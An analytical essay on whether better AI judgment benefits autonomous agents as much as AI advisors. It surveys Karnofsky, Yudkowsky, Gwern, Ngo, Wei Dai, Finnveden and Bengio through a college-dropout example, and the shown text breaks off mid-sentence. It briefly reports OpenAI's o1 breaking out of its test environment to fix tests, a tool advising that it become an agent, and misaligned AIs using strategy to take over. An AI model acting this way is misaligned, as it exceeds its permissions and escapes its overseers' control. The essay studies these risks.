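# Do AI judgment skills serve advisors and autonomous agents alike?

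## Judgment, advisors and agents

The fungibility argument is that the abilities an AI system needs to help people make decisions are general, so AI systems that plan and act on their own can use any improvement in them just as well. ("Fungible" means interchangeable.) If this is right, work meant to help people decide more wisely also makes autonomous AI more capable.

Much planned work depends on whether AI judgment skills serve advisors and autonomous agents alike. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research group Forethought, describes a field that aims to get AI systems to give answers that lead people toward the truth, and to build tools that improve how their users reason. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2025) argues for building AI forecasters, fact-checkers and negotiation tools. Qureshi expects advanced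 AI to force institutions to make higher-stakes decisions in less time. Only a handful of projects build such tools, while billions go into broadly capable agents, so Qureshi thinks a small extra effort might get the tools built sooner, before riskier capabilities arrive.

But Qureshi also considers the objection that systems that are great at forecasting "might dangerously boost AI planning capabilities". If that is fully right, a grant for AI forecasting also funds better autonomous planners, and much of the reason for developing the tools sooner is gone. One of Qureshi's replies is to choose applications that contribute less to dangerous capabilities, such as fact-checking rather than strategic planning. That reply works only if the fungibility argument is at least partly false, so that some improvements help advised people more than they help agents.

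### The steps of a decision

"Judgment" in this debate covers forecasting what would follow from each option, weighing the options by their payoffs, and deliberating about how to do both. A payoff is how good or bad an outcome is for the person or group the decision is meant to serve, and losses count as negative payoffs. An advisor is an AI system that produces a report or recommendation, which a person (the advised person) may follow or ignore. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps without needing approval for each one.

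"Advisor" and "agent" describe how a system is set up, not the model inside it. A language model that answers a dean's questions in a chat window is an advisor. The same model becomes an agent when it is given access to the college's email and booking systems and left running overnight. The fungibility argument is initially appealing largely because the same model can fill both roles.

Suppose, for example, that a college must decide whether to support a student who may drop out. The student is 27, entered with a rank of 120 out of 200, has no scholarship, and passed none of nine courses in the first two semesters. Unnecessary support costs the college 100, while failing to support a student who then drops out costs it 1,000. The case comes from an experiment on small language models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026).

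Somebody first has to generate the options. Here there are two, offering academic support or holding back, though a real college might also consider a phone call, a bursary or a lighter timetable. The next steps are to forecast how likely the student is to drop out and to combine that forecast with the costs. Throughout, somebody also has to decide how long to think, for instance whether to look up the attendance record before settling on a number. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* counts choices about the amount of computation as actions internal to the system. Finally, somebody chooses one of the options.

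The weighing step has an exact form when there are two options and two ways to go wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the student drops out, $c_{FP}$ the cost of needless support (a false positive) and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed dropout (a false negative). Both costs measure how much worse the mistake is than the right action in the same situation, so the right action counts as zero. Support is a mistake only if the student would have stayed, which has probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Holding back is a mistake only if the student leaves, so its expected cost is $p\,c_{FN}$. Support is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

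$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge p^{*} = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

With the college's costs, $p^{*} = 100/1{,}100 \approx 0.091$, so the college should offer support when the forecast chance of dropout is above one in eleven. At a forecast of 30 percent, offering support has an expected cost of 70 and holding back has an expected cost of 300, so the college should offer support. At 5 percent, the expected costs are 95 and 50, so it should hold back.

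If the two costs are swapped, so that needless support costs 1,000 and a missed dropout costs 100, the threshold rises to 0.909, and the same 30 percent forecast becomes a clear reason to do nothing. If one cost is missing, there is no threshold, so even a good forecast isn't enough to decide. Yamin and colleagues built such versions of the case, replacing one cost with an irrelevant sentence (the intervention takes about 45 minutes). The correct response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide.

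None of this arithmetic depends on who acts on the result. The differences between advisor and agent lie on either side of it.

| Step | In the dropout case | Advisor | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate options | Support, or hold back | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast outcomes | 30 percent chance of dropout | Yes | Yes |
| Weigh by payoffs | Expected cost of 70 against 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Decide how long to think | Check attendance first, or not | Yes | Yes |
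| Choose | Support comes out ahead | As a recommendation | As a commitment |
| Learn what the person wants | Ask the dean what a missed dropout really costs | Yes | Not as a separate task |
| Report | Explain the 30 percent and the threshold | Yes | Not required |
| Execute | Write to the student, book a tutor | No | Yes |
| Monitor and correct | Notice that the student never replied, try again | No | Yes |

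The row on learning what the person wants needs a qualification, because an agent also needs payoffs and will make bad decisions if they are badly specified. But its operator can often specify them once, before it runs on many students. An advisor works with a particular dean, who may never have put a number on how bad a missed dropout is, may know things about the student that aren't in the file, and may misread "30 percent" as "probably fine". One of the main disagreements is whether handling all this is a serious skill or a small addition to the calculation.

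### Karnofsky's two-step program

The clearest statement of the shared calculation comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was arguing for advisors and then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012) criticised a research organisation, later renamed MIRI, that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints, reprinted in full in the post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His "tool" is close to the advisor described above.

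Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps. The software scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky generalised this into a two-step program. In step 1, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. In step 2, the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of the recommended action and which other actions also scored well. The agent instead executes the action.

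For the college, the data are the student's record, the parameter is negative expected cost, and the output of step 1 is "support". A tool then shows the dean that recommendation along with the figures 70 and 300, whereas an agent writes to the student.

Karnofsky argued for safety that wherever programmers can separate step 1 from step 2, they can choose the reporting version of step 2, and he thought most or all existing software allowed this. He expected a very capable AI in tool mode to be extremely useful and far safer than the same AI in agent mode. But if one programmer can replace "execute" with "summarise", another can change it back. Commenters under the *Objection 2* post saw this at once. One made an early form of the fungibility argument, writing that whoever has the technology for a general-purpose tool will have the technology for a general-purpose agent, and that demand for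 agents would not be any lower than it already was.

The program is a sketch that gives "summarise" and "execute" one line each, though neither is easy. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) listed understanding the user and explaining things to the user among four components that Karnofsky's design left unexplained. "Execute" is no simpler when it means weeks of emails, missed appointments and changes of plan, with a return to step 1 after each surprise.

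It is also unclear whether capable AI systems can be separated into a part that scores actions and a part that executes them, as Karnofsky supposed. His intuition, which he held without high confidence, was that intelligence inherently involves listing and scoring actions before executing any of them. By 2016 he had not given up on tools, but he saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. A system that learned to act by trial and error may have no separate scoring module that anyone could extract and connect to a display.

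### A narrower meaning of "judgment"

Some economists use the word for only one of the steps above. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the textbook problem of choice under uncertainty. A decision maker picks an action $x$ without knowing the state of the world $\theta$. A prediction delivers a signal $s$, which changes how likely each state is, and the decision maker then solves

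$$\max_{x}\int u(x,\theta)\,dF(\theta \mid s),$$

where $u$ gives the payoff of each action in each state and $F(\theta \mid s)$ is the distribution over states after the signal. The textbook takes $u$ as known. Agrawal and his co-authors ask where it comes from, and they reserve "judgment" for the costly work of finding out. Everything AI had recently become good at, they argue, belongs on the prediction side.

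Their first example is a bank handling a credit card transaction that may be fraudulent. A machine can estimate the probability of fraud, but somebody still has to work out how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. In the college's case, the 30 percent is a prediction, while the 100 and the 1,000 come from judgment.

They also assume that judgment in this sense requires human understanding and "is not a prediction problem". That assumption was easier to defend in 2019. Language models can now readily give a figure for what a missed dropout costs a college, though the figure may not match what this particular college cares about.

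The answer to the fungibility question depends on which meaning of "judgment" is used. In the economists' usage, AI improves prediction and people supply judgment. Their model treats the two as generally complementary, so long as judgment is not too difficult, because a better forecast makes it more worthwhile for a person to work out the payoffs. That seems to favour advised people in particular. In the broader usage, judgment includes forecasting, so better forecasting is itself a gain in AI judgment, which an agent can use too. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore disagree about whether "AI judgment" favours advisors, only because they differ on whether the term includes forecasting. The broader usage fits the hopes that Qureshi and Forethought describe, since AI forecasting is among the first things they want.

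However, Agrawal and colleagues rightly note in the 2019 chapter that it is fairly easy to describe what a self-driving car should do in each situation. People can therefore encode the judgment in the car ahead of time, and once they have done so, the car can act on better predictions by itself.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes payoff judgment, knowing which action suits a given state, from opportunity judgment, noticing that something could be improved. Automation requires people to specify judgment in advance, and because judgment and good tools tend to complement each other, the paper suggests that full automation may become less likely as tools improve. This result comes from a model, not from observations of firms, but it shows one way the fungibility argument could fail. A college that has written down the values 100 and 1,000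 for all its students can hand the calculation to an agent. That is much harder, however good the forecasts are, if staff work out afresh what each departure would mean, because one student may leave for a good job and another after an illness.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that AI judgment is fungible can mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

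The weakest version of the claim is that an agent can reuse an advisor's outputs. The agent sends the student's record to a forecasting system, gets back 0.30, compares it with 0.091 and writes to the student. Nobody has to retrain anything. If Karnofsky's step 1 is a separable component, reuse follows almost immediately. It could still fail, for example, where the advisor's output is a long memo of competing considerations that only a person with local knowledge can turn into a decision, or where the agent takes hundreds of small steps and can't wait ten minutes for a report on each.

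Transfer is the claim that training a model for judgment makes that same model a better agent. Karnofsky's program doesn't bear on this claim, because nothing in the program learns. Training a model on thousands of past students might make it well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often students actually leave. The same training might or might not make it better at noticing that its email to a student had bounced. Only experiments can settle this, and even if they found no transfer, an agent could still reuse the forecaster by consulting it as a separate system.

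The version that matters most for deciding what to fund is "no advantage", the claim that agents gain at least as much from an improvement in AI judgment as advised people do. Showing that agents gain something is not enough to support this claim, because it compares two gains. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an old forecaster put a student's risk at 5 percent and a new one correctly puts it at 20 percent. Holding back has an expected cost of 200 and support an expected cost of 80, so switching to support saves 120. An agent that follows its own calculation and carries out the support competently captures the full 120. If staff at the college follow the new recommendation only 60 percent of the time and otherwise hold back as before, they capture 72 on average, and "no advantage" holds. But if the agent bungles half of the support it attempts, and a bungled attempt costs the same as no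 attempt, it captures only 60, so the advised staff gain more from the same forecast and the same threshold.

So someone can fully accept reuse, and even a fair amount of transfer, and still think better AI judgment is worth more to people than to agents. Whether they are right depends on how often people follow good advice and how well agents carry out good plans, and step 1 includes neither quantity.

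## The case that better judgment serves agents as much as advisors

The fungibility argument starts from what a good advisor must contain. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky argued that a planning advisor and an agent would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside. Whoever built either one would have to give it a predictive model of the world and get it to identify the person in that model whose wishes count. He compared doubting this to supposing that an expert in optimising sales for an orange company could not do the same for a banana company.

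Yudkowsky was partly arguing about staffing. He took Karnofsky to imply that specialists in the safety of agents would have nothing to do if everyone built tools, and he replied that he would assemble mostly the same team for either project. This is a weaker claim than fungibility, because two projects can need the same experts even if progress on one doesn't help the other. His account of the advisor's parts is more relevant to fungibility.

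### What a planning advisor contains

Karnofsky had also written a more detailed version of his two-step program, which predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the best one. Yudkowsky found four components unexplained in the detailed version: a grasp of what the user wants, a world model, a way to search for plans, and a way to explain the result to the user.

Both advisors and agents can use a world model. A system that predicts how support will affect a struggling student needs much the same knowledge whether it then writes to the dean or to the student. A later theorem also shows that agents able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain some kind of world model.

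The college has only two options and a program can score both, so the search for plans is easy to overlook. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky's example was A*, a textbook method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial routes to extend. A faster variant, weighted A*, guarantees only a route whose length is within a known factor of the shortest. So the recommendation depends on the search method as well as the user's goal, even if the program can predict the exact length of every route it looks at.

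Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much harder search can get. Forecasting is easy here, because anyone can compute exactly where a given sequence of moves leads. Yet by his account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a computer algorithm that solves any position in at most 20. Researchers did this by working out the puzzle's structure and writing code that searched it in a way no brain does, rather than by using the planning ability people are born with. Yudkowsky concluded that an advisor whose plans beat humanity's best must be able to do original computer science research and write its own code.

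If he is right, an advisor at that level already has abilities that would be very useful to an agent. But the argument applies only to plans that are hard to find and better than any that people have found. A forecaster that correctly raises its estimate of a student's risk from 5 percent to 20 percent improves the college's decision without discovering a new plan, and it may need no research ability.

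Some of Karnofsky's defenders thought Yudkowsky had the wrong kind of system in mind. One commenter under Yudkowsky's reply wrote that a tool is a decision support system like Google Maps, and that there are no "dark secrets" in the A* search algorithm. Programmers reduce a small part of the world to a network, mark a start and an end, and run the search. On this view, tools would suit arranging products on shelves but not planning a company's strategy. Others answered that narrow systems already existed, so nobody needed to propose them. Karnofsky had said in an earlier conversation with Jaan Tallinn that he did not think of his tool as necessarily narrow.

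The defenders are right that route search contains no hidden agent, but this helps their case less than it seems to, because a component with no goals of its own can still be exactly what an agent needs. A driverless car, for example, can use the same route search.

Understanding what the user wants and explaining the result give the fungibility argument less support, because both skills concern the user. Yudkowsky wanted to show that they are hard. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for it is a tree of billions of move sequences. A useful explanation also has to leave things out, which requires knowing what matters to the listener. If two plans would rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house but one would destroy her music collection, an advisor that doesn't know music is valuable may not mention the difference. But the harder these skills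 are to build, the more of the work on a good advisor goes into abilities that an agent with nobody to report to wouldn't need.

Karnofsky answered in the comments by proposing to keep the explanations simple. His program would compute a plan, print it by a fixed procedure that pursues no goal, answer questions about its effects by another fixed procedure, and contain no code for carrying anything out. People would inspect the plan, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and implement them by other means. Yudkowsky doubted that fixed procedures would be enough. He suspected that talking to people involves reasoning about consequences, because a speaker has to predict which statements people will understand and which they will misunderstand. If so, explanation is less specific to advisors than it looks, and an agent that has to negotiate with people could use it too. Karnofsky replied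 that he couldn't make sense of Google Maps's raw calculations, but its developers had found a display that drivers understand.

### Why agents might be better even at thinking

Yudkowsky's claim was that advisors and agents share parts. Gwern Branwen, who writes as Gwern, goes further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful. One of his arguments, which he calls a "trivial proof", is that an agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and so can always behave as a tool. Where action doesn't help, the agent does as well as the tool, and where action does help, it can do better. Let $\Pi_T$ be the set of strategies open to a tool, $\Pi_A$ the set open to an agent, and $V(\pi)$ a measure of how well strategy $\pi$ works. Every tool strategy is also open to the agent, so

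$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_A}V(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_T}V(\pi).$$

Gwern's argument requires that the agent have enough data to learn when to stop acting and look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. He also acknowledges that a reader could accept the proof and still think that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

Even when the conditions hold, the inequality compares the best agent with the best tool at one moment, whereas "no advantage" is a claim about gains. Suppose better forecasting raises the best tool's score from 60 to 75 and the best agent's from 80 to 82. The agent is ahead before and after, but the tool gains 15 points and the agent gains 2. The inequality would also hold if the tool had gained 2 points and the agent 15.

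The comparison also leaves out the person being advised. A dean who knows that the student has just lost a parent can combine this with the advisor's 30 percent, but an agent that doesn't know about the death can't take it into account. The agent could ask the dean, but then it would be relying on the dean much as an advisor does.

A more substantial argument in the essay is that choosing what to compute and observe makes a system better at inference itself. A neural network can learn which parts of its input to focus on and how long to work on a hard case. During training, a system can pick the examples it will learn most from. Gwern cites a theoretical result that, on a toy problem, picking examples this way reduces the number a learner needs to bring its error down to $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

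Suppose points on a line from 0 to 1 are labelled "no" up to some unknown cut-off and "yes" beyond it. A learner who is given the labels of random points needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. A learner who can choose the points needs only 10, because asking about the middle of the remaining interval halves it each time, and $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

Gwern's examples include AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human moves. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

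However, most of these choices don't require freedom to act on the world. An advisor can think for longer, look up the attendance record and ask for a missing cost, and still leave the decision to the dean. So Gwern's examples are mainly a reason to build excellent advisors with the methods that produce agents. They give some support for transfer, since a system that has learned to investigate well has learned to choose at least one kind of action. Permission to email students might improve the forecast if the system learned from the replies, but staff could also send the emails and pass the replies on.

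Language models fit poorly with the claim that tools lag behind agents in intelligence, because they got much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text. Gwern instead took them as a sign that agent-like planning could arise inside a tool. He had considered this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. This weakens his claim about inference but strengthens the case for fungibility, because training purely for prediction had produced a model that could imitate an agent when a user asked it to.

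The boundary between advisor and agent also becomes less clear when people follow advice without much thought. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic it is predicting, and Google gets data on what the drivers do next. Gwern suggests it might count as a "secret agent". He also describes how YouTube switched its recommender from predicting the next video to learning from the later effects of each recommendation. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Viewers can ignore a recommendation, so the system is still an advisor in form. But as the share of advice that people follow approaches 100 percent, an advisor gains nearly as much from a better forecast as an equally competent agent would.

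### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument is that the reward for removing human review grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes an hour to analyse a student's case and the dean takes an hour to review the analysis. If a better AI finishes in one minute, the total falls from 120 minutes to 61, so the college works only about twice as fast. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Removing the dean's review would have halved the time with the old AI, but with the new one it cuts the time from 61 minutes to one.

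Human errors can add to the pressure. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders, but later the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 teams increasingly won because their program could exploit the opposing human's mistakes, even misclicks.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes a similar claim about much more capable systems: as they improve, it becomes harder to stay competitive without deferring to them on more and more decisions. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies are already trying to build agents because agents make business sense and users want them.

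How much the delay from human review matters depends on the decision. A high-frequency trading firm that waits a second for a human loses the trade, while a college that reviews its students once a semester loses almost nothing by waiting a day. It also matters whether the AI has become faster or more accurate. The dean's review wastes much of the benefit of a faster forecast, but a more accurate forecast improves each decision however long the review takes, unless the dean wrongly overrules it. So the delay is a good reason to think people will often choose agents, but a weaker reason to think agents gain more from each improvement in accuracy.

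Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes another way an advisor can become an agent, which is by recommending it. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful one, so for many goals the best plan will be to turn it into an agent. A very good advisor might tell the college to let it deal with the students directly. Commenters objected that a tool told to do something and stop will stop. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. He was confident only about a toy setup and thought it would take much longer to find out how far the result generalises. The college could also count loss of control against a plan, and then this one might not come out best.

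### Does it matter who carries out the plan?

Armstrong's tool still needs a person to accept its plan. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued at length online about how much difference that makes. Ngo found it plausible that people would build AI systems that understand the world significantly better than humans do but are significantly less agentic. He expected that systems that had mostly learned to make predictions would lack much of the machinery humans use to pursue goals. GPT-3 seemed to him some evidence for this, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent.

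Yudkowsky replied that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones. The two tasks have so much in common that training on red cars also produces the ability to drive blue ones, whether anyone wants it or not. He thought that solving hard intellectual problems and achieving things in the world overlapped in a similar way. He saw GPT-3 as a huge number of memorised, shallow patterns interacting, and he suspected that simply making such models larger would not lead to general intelligence.

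Ngo answered that a system may lack a skill simply because nobody trained it. He imagined an AI that runs scientific experiments over hours or days and is very good at finding patterns in the data, but forgets what it is doing when it runs for a week or a month. Yudkowsky brought up Transformer-XL, an earlier language model. As he remembered it, the model was trained with an attention window of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and then coped with about 4,000. That tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo, but a hundredfold one would have surprised him a little, though not Yudkowsky. By this point they disagreed about how far such skills extend beyond their training, which experiments can measure.

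Later, Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select the plans. If an AI designs molecular machines, he said, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or humans retype them into an email.

Ngo then proposed a purer case, a planner that returns a plan for any goal in any situation, even an imaginary one. Yudkowsky granted that this was a coherent thing to build and might be somewhat safer. But the same planner, unchanged, would plan for the actual world if someone gave it that as its hypothetical situation. The moderator, Nate Soares, pointed out that the planner would still only be describing plans. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but replied that the planner was "only one line of outer shell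 command away" from the dangerous version, meaning that a single instruction to the computer's operating system could turn one into the other.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a later attempt to restate the exchange, says the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that the mistake is to place it in the AI that decides and acts. *LLMs as a planning overhang* similarly argues that language models used as tools don't directly give anyone an AI that threatens humanity's existence, but will act as an accelerant when dangerous agents arrive.

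This is a strong case for reuse, especially for plans like the DNA sequence, which someone can carry out by copying. But one shell command would only start a plan to keep a student in college. The plan would then need weeks of further work, which a system like Ngo's would do badly because it loses track of what it is doing after a week.

Ngo also suggested limiting the planner to short, high-level descriptions. Yudkowsky replied that if such a plan was hard to come up with, the system must have understood many complicated details to find it. That seems right for hard plans, and it means that keeping an advisor's output short does little to limit the advisor's ability. But an agent would still have to fill in the missing details before it could use the output.

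The conversation was mostly about systems powerful enough to design nanotechnology. Yudkowsky accepted that AIs already outperformed humans at quite a few tasks without very general search abilities, and he thought it might be much easier to build a superhuman theorem prover that was not an agent. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo started from similar evidence. AIs had met several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected them to need.

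*Aren't AIs just tools?* relies more on later models. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and predicts that AIs will behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. The o1 case is good evidence that a language model can take initiative. But o1 differed from earlier models in many ways, so the case can't show that better judgment in particular caused this.

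### Good reasoning where data are scarce

Ben Goldhaber's *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that trustworthy AI advisors could warn people against a runaway process in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. The advisors would need "good epistemics", which roughly means using reliable methods to find out what is true and avoiding self-deception. In a 2026 comment on the proposal, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, raised a more specific form of the problem. He asked whether anyone could achieve good epistemics in fields where data are scarce without greatly increasing AI capabilities in general.

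Wei Dai pointed out that AI systems learn much less from each example than people do. They compensate with more examples, so they can become superhuman in games, mathematics and coding, where data or feedback are plentiful, but they lag in philosophy and long-term real-world strategy. One solution would be to make AIs learn as efficiently as humans. But a system that could learn sound strategy from a few dozen historical cases could presumably also learn an unfamiliar job from a few attempts, which would make it a much better agent. Wei Dai asked how, if there is no other way, people can make sure that work on good epistemics doesn't succeed before the world is ready in other areas, such as AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend).

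Yudkowsky's comparison with cars left it vague what judging and acting have in common. Wei Dai suggested a candidate, the ability to learn from little data, but he raised it as a question, and Goldhaber replied with some other possible routes. Scarce data also affects only some kinds of judgment. A college with records on thousands of past students has plenty of feedback for its dropout forecasts, so those forecasts could improve without any advance in learning from little data.

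In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), Wei Dai proposes making AIs better at strategy. He suggests that sufficiently competent AIs may realise they are not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to safely develop more capable successors. They might then persuade humans to pause AI development, or help humans bring about a pause. Dai addresses the idea to people who are relatively confident that near-human-level AIs will be aligned but worry about the rest of the transition. He warns that if those AIs are not aligned, better strategy could let them take over more easily.

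This warning is the fungibility argument applied to strategy. Wei Dai doesn't need to refute it, because his proposal doesn't require the AIs to remain advisors. Better strategy would serve whatever goals the AIs have, so whether it does good depends mostly on those goals. Someone confident about alignment could accept that judgment is completely fungible and still want to fund work on improving it.

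He also thinks strategy may be easier to improve than philosophy, partly because high-level strategy is continuous with lower-level strategy, which is easier to train. That continuity makes agents more likely to benefit too, since they need lower-level strategy for any long task.

Several commenters expected AIs to become strategically competent anyway. Goldhaber thought strategic competence would largely improve along with general capabilities, whereas the shared and trusted epistemics he favours would need deliberate work on validation, auditing and institutions. Another expected strategic competence to improve because it fits the current direction of AI development, and worried about a system that was strategically competent but moderately misaligned.

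None of them offered measurements. If they are right, a more capable model will also be a better strategist. Wei Dai's question about epistemics was the reverse, whether work on good reasoning makes a model more capable in general, and their expectation doesn't answer it. But it does make funding such work less important, because if strategic competence is coming anyway, extra money mainly changes how soon both advisors and agents have it.

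## The case that understanding can be advanced ahead of acting

Someone can accept that autonomous agents will also use better judgment and still want to fund work that improves it. Some work might improve AI systems' understanding of the world much more than their ability to change it, and people who want wiser decisions could look for that work.

Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that AI's understanding can be advanced ahead of its ability to act. He wants AI systems to be unusually good, for their general level of ability, at helping people find out what is true. Part of this is being better at understanding and predicting the world than at building new technology. Another part is that developers, and not only the AI, should be able to use what it knows for their own goals.

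### Understanding and building

Finnveden suspects, though he isn't confident, that it would be good for understanding to advance ahead of building. His main examples of understanding are forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and his examples of building are coding, AI research, biological research and making robots. New technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and better understanding could help people prevent both.

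Finnveden gives four reasons to expect that understanding the world can be advanced separately from building technology. Building usually provides better feedback. A programmer can run the tests a minute after changing the code, while a minister who signs a treaty may never learn what would have happened without it. Accurate mathematical models are also easier to make for technology, and more useful there. Technology tends to divide into specialised parts, whereas understanding relies more on combining messy evidence from many fields. Finally, questions about the world are more often political, so a good method for answering them has to correct for biases that rarely matter when debugging a program.

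Finnveden grants that all four have exceptions. He concludes only that the methods that help most with understanding will differ somewhat from those that help most with building. The college's dropout forecast is one exception, because there are so many old records to learn from that improving it is a lot like ordinary engineering. The question of whether the college should still teach the same subjects in twenty years is a better example of what he means by understanding.

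A bigger problem with using this contrast against the fungibility argument is that acting includes more than building. An agent that runs a company or lobbies for a law needs to predict how people will behave and to have a strategy, and Finnveden counts both as understanding. So even if his contrast is right, it shows only that better judgment may do little for agents that write code or design proteins. Agents that negotiate could still benefit a great deal.

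### Knowledge that doesn't reach people

Finnveden's case for elicitation is stronger. Suppose someone trains an AI to predict the stock market. The AI could develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer would see only the predicted prices. If the AI predicted a fall because it had worked out that a bank was close to collapse, a finance minister who saw the forecast might not learn the reason for it.

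Making the predictor more accurate wouldn't solve the minister's problem, so Finnveden favours three kinds of research on getting at what models already know. Scalable oversight helps people check an AI's work, typically by letting them use the AI itself. Weak-to-strong generalization is the study of what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. Research on "eliciting latent knowledge" aims to get a model to reveal what it knows when no feedback can directly reward honesty. Finnveden expects all three to help most where feedback is poor, and so to help understanding more than building.

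Elicitation clearly helps people more than agents. An agent that trades on the predicted prices already benefits from whatever the model has learned about the bank, so elicitation adds very little for it, but the minister gains something new. Elicitation also makes it harder for an AI with its own goals to surprise its developers with knowledge they didn't know it had.

Elicitation is useful for agents as well as advisors, though. Finnveden points out that without it, people may be able to use an AI's full abilities only for goals that are easy to measure, such as predicting a price correctly. If better methods remove that limit, developers can also train agents to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Work on forecasting or strategy will also usually add some new abilities while eliciting existing ones. Finnveden expects that, on balance, this work will somewhat reduce the stock of abilities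 that people can't elicit, but he isn't fully confident and has no measurements.

### Leaving agents to industry

Finnveden also suggests avoiding work that others will do better. AI companies already have huge incentives to build agents that can work for longer and to learn how to train models on synthetic data. Both would improve AI judgment considerably, but a small project would add little to either.

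He would also avoid methods that larger models will soon make obsolete. This follows from the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods able to use more computing power tend to beat those that build in human knowledge. A forecasting tool with a fixed series of hand-designed steps would probably not last long.

He thinks one project that passes both tests is getting AIs to produce forecasting data. Some AIs would write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others would forecast the answers, and others would read the paper the next day and score the forecasts. Events one to twelve months away would provide fewer results, so researchers would instruct systems to reason in different ways and compare their accuracy. Events more than a year away would provide no results to train on, so people would have to decide which reasoning to reward, guided by what had worked over shorter periods.

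For this last step, Finnveden wants lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. A 100,000-word prompt that improves forecasts for reasons nobody can follow would be much less useful. This slightly favours people advised by AI, because an agent could use either, while a person can learn only from the lesson.

However, forecasting may no longer be neglected enough to pass the industry test. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that investors probably already have an appetite for it. The article also describes a change that helps Finnveden's case. Two years earlier, model quality was the main obstacle to building tools that help people reason. Now many useful tools could run on existing models, but nobody has put in the effort to build them. Giving a college that lacks one a good way to question an existing forecaster would help its staff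 without making any model more capable.

### A predictor without goals

Finnveden's proposal is about choosing research projects. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would instead build the separation between understanding and acting into the AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals.

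They argue that an AI must have intelligence, "affordances" (the things it is able to do), and goals (preferences for some outcomes over others) to be a dangerous agent. They think removing any one of the three would prevent most of the ways people could lose control of an AI. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and be able to do nothing except estimate probabilities.

By their definition, a chess program has a preference because it favours winning over losing, while a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities doesn't. The classifier would have one if its training artificially gave one class twice the weight of another. By this standard, the college shouldn't build its costs of 100 and 1,000 into the training of its dropout model. The model should report 30 percent, and someone should apply the costs afterwards.

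Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories of what causes what, and an "inference machine" would use them to estimate the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$. Ideally, it would average the predictions of every theory $T$, weighted by how probable the theory is given the data $D$:

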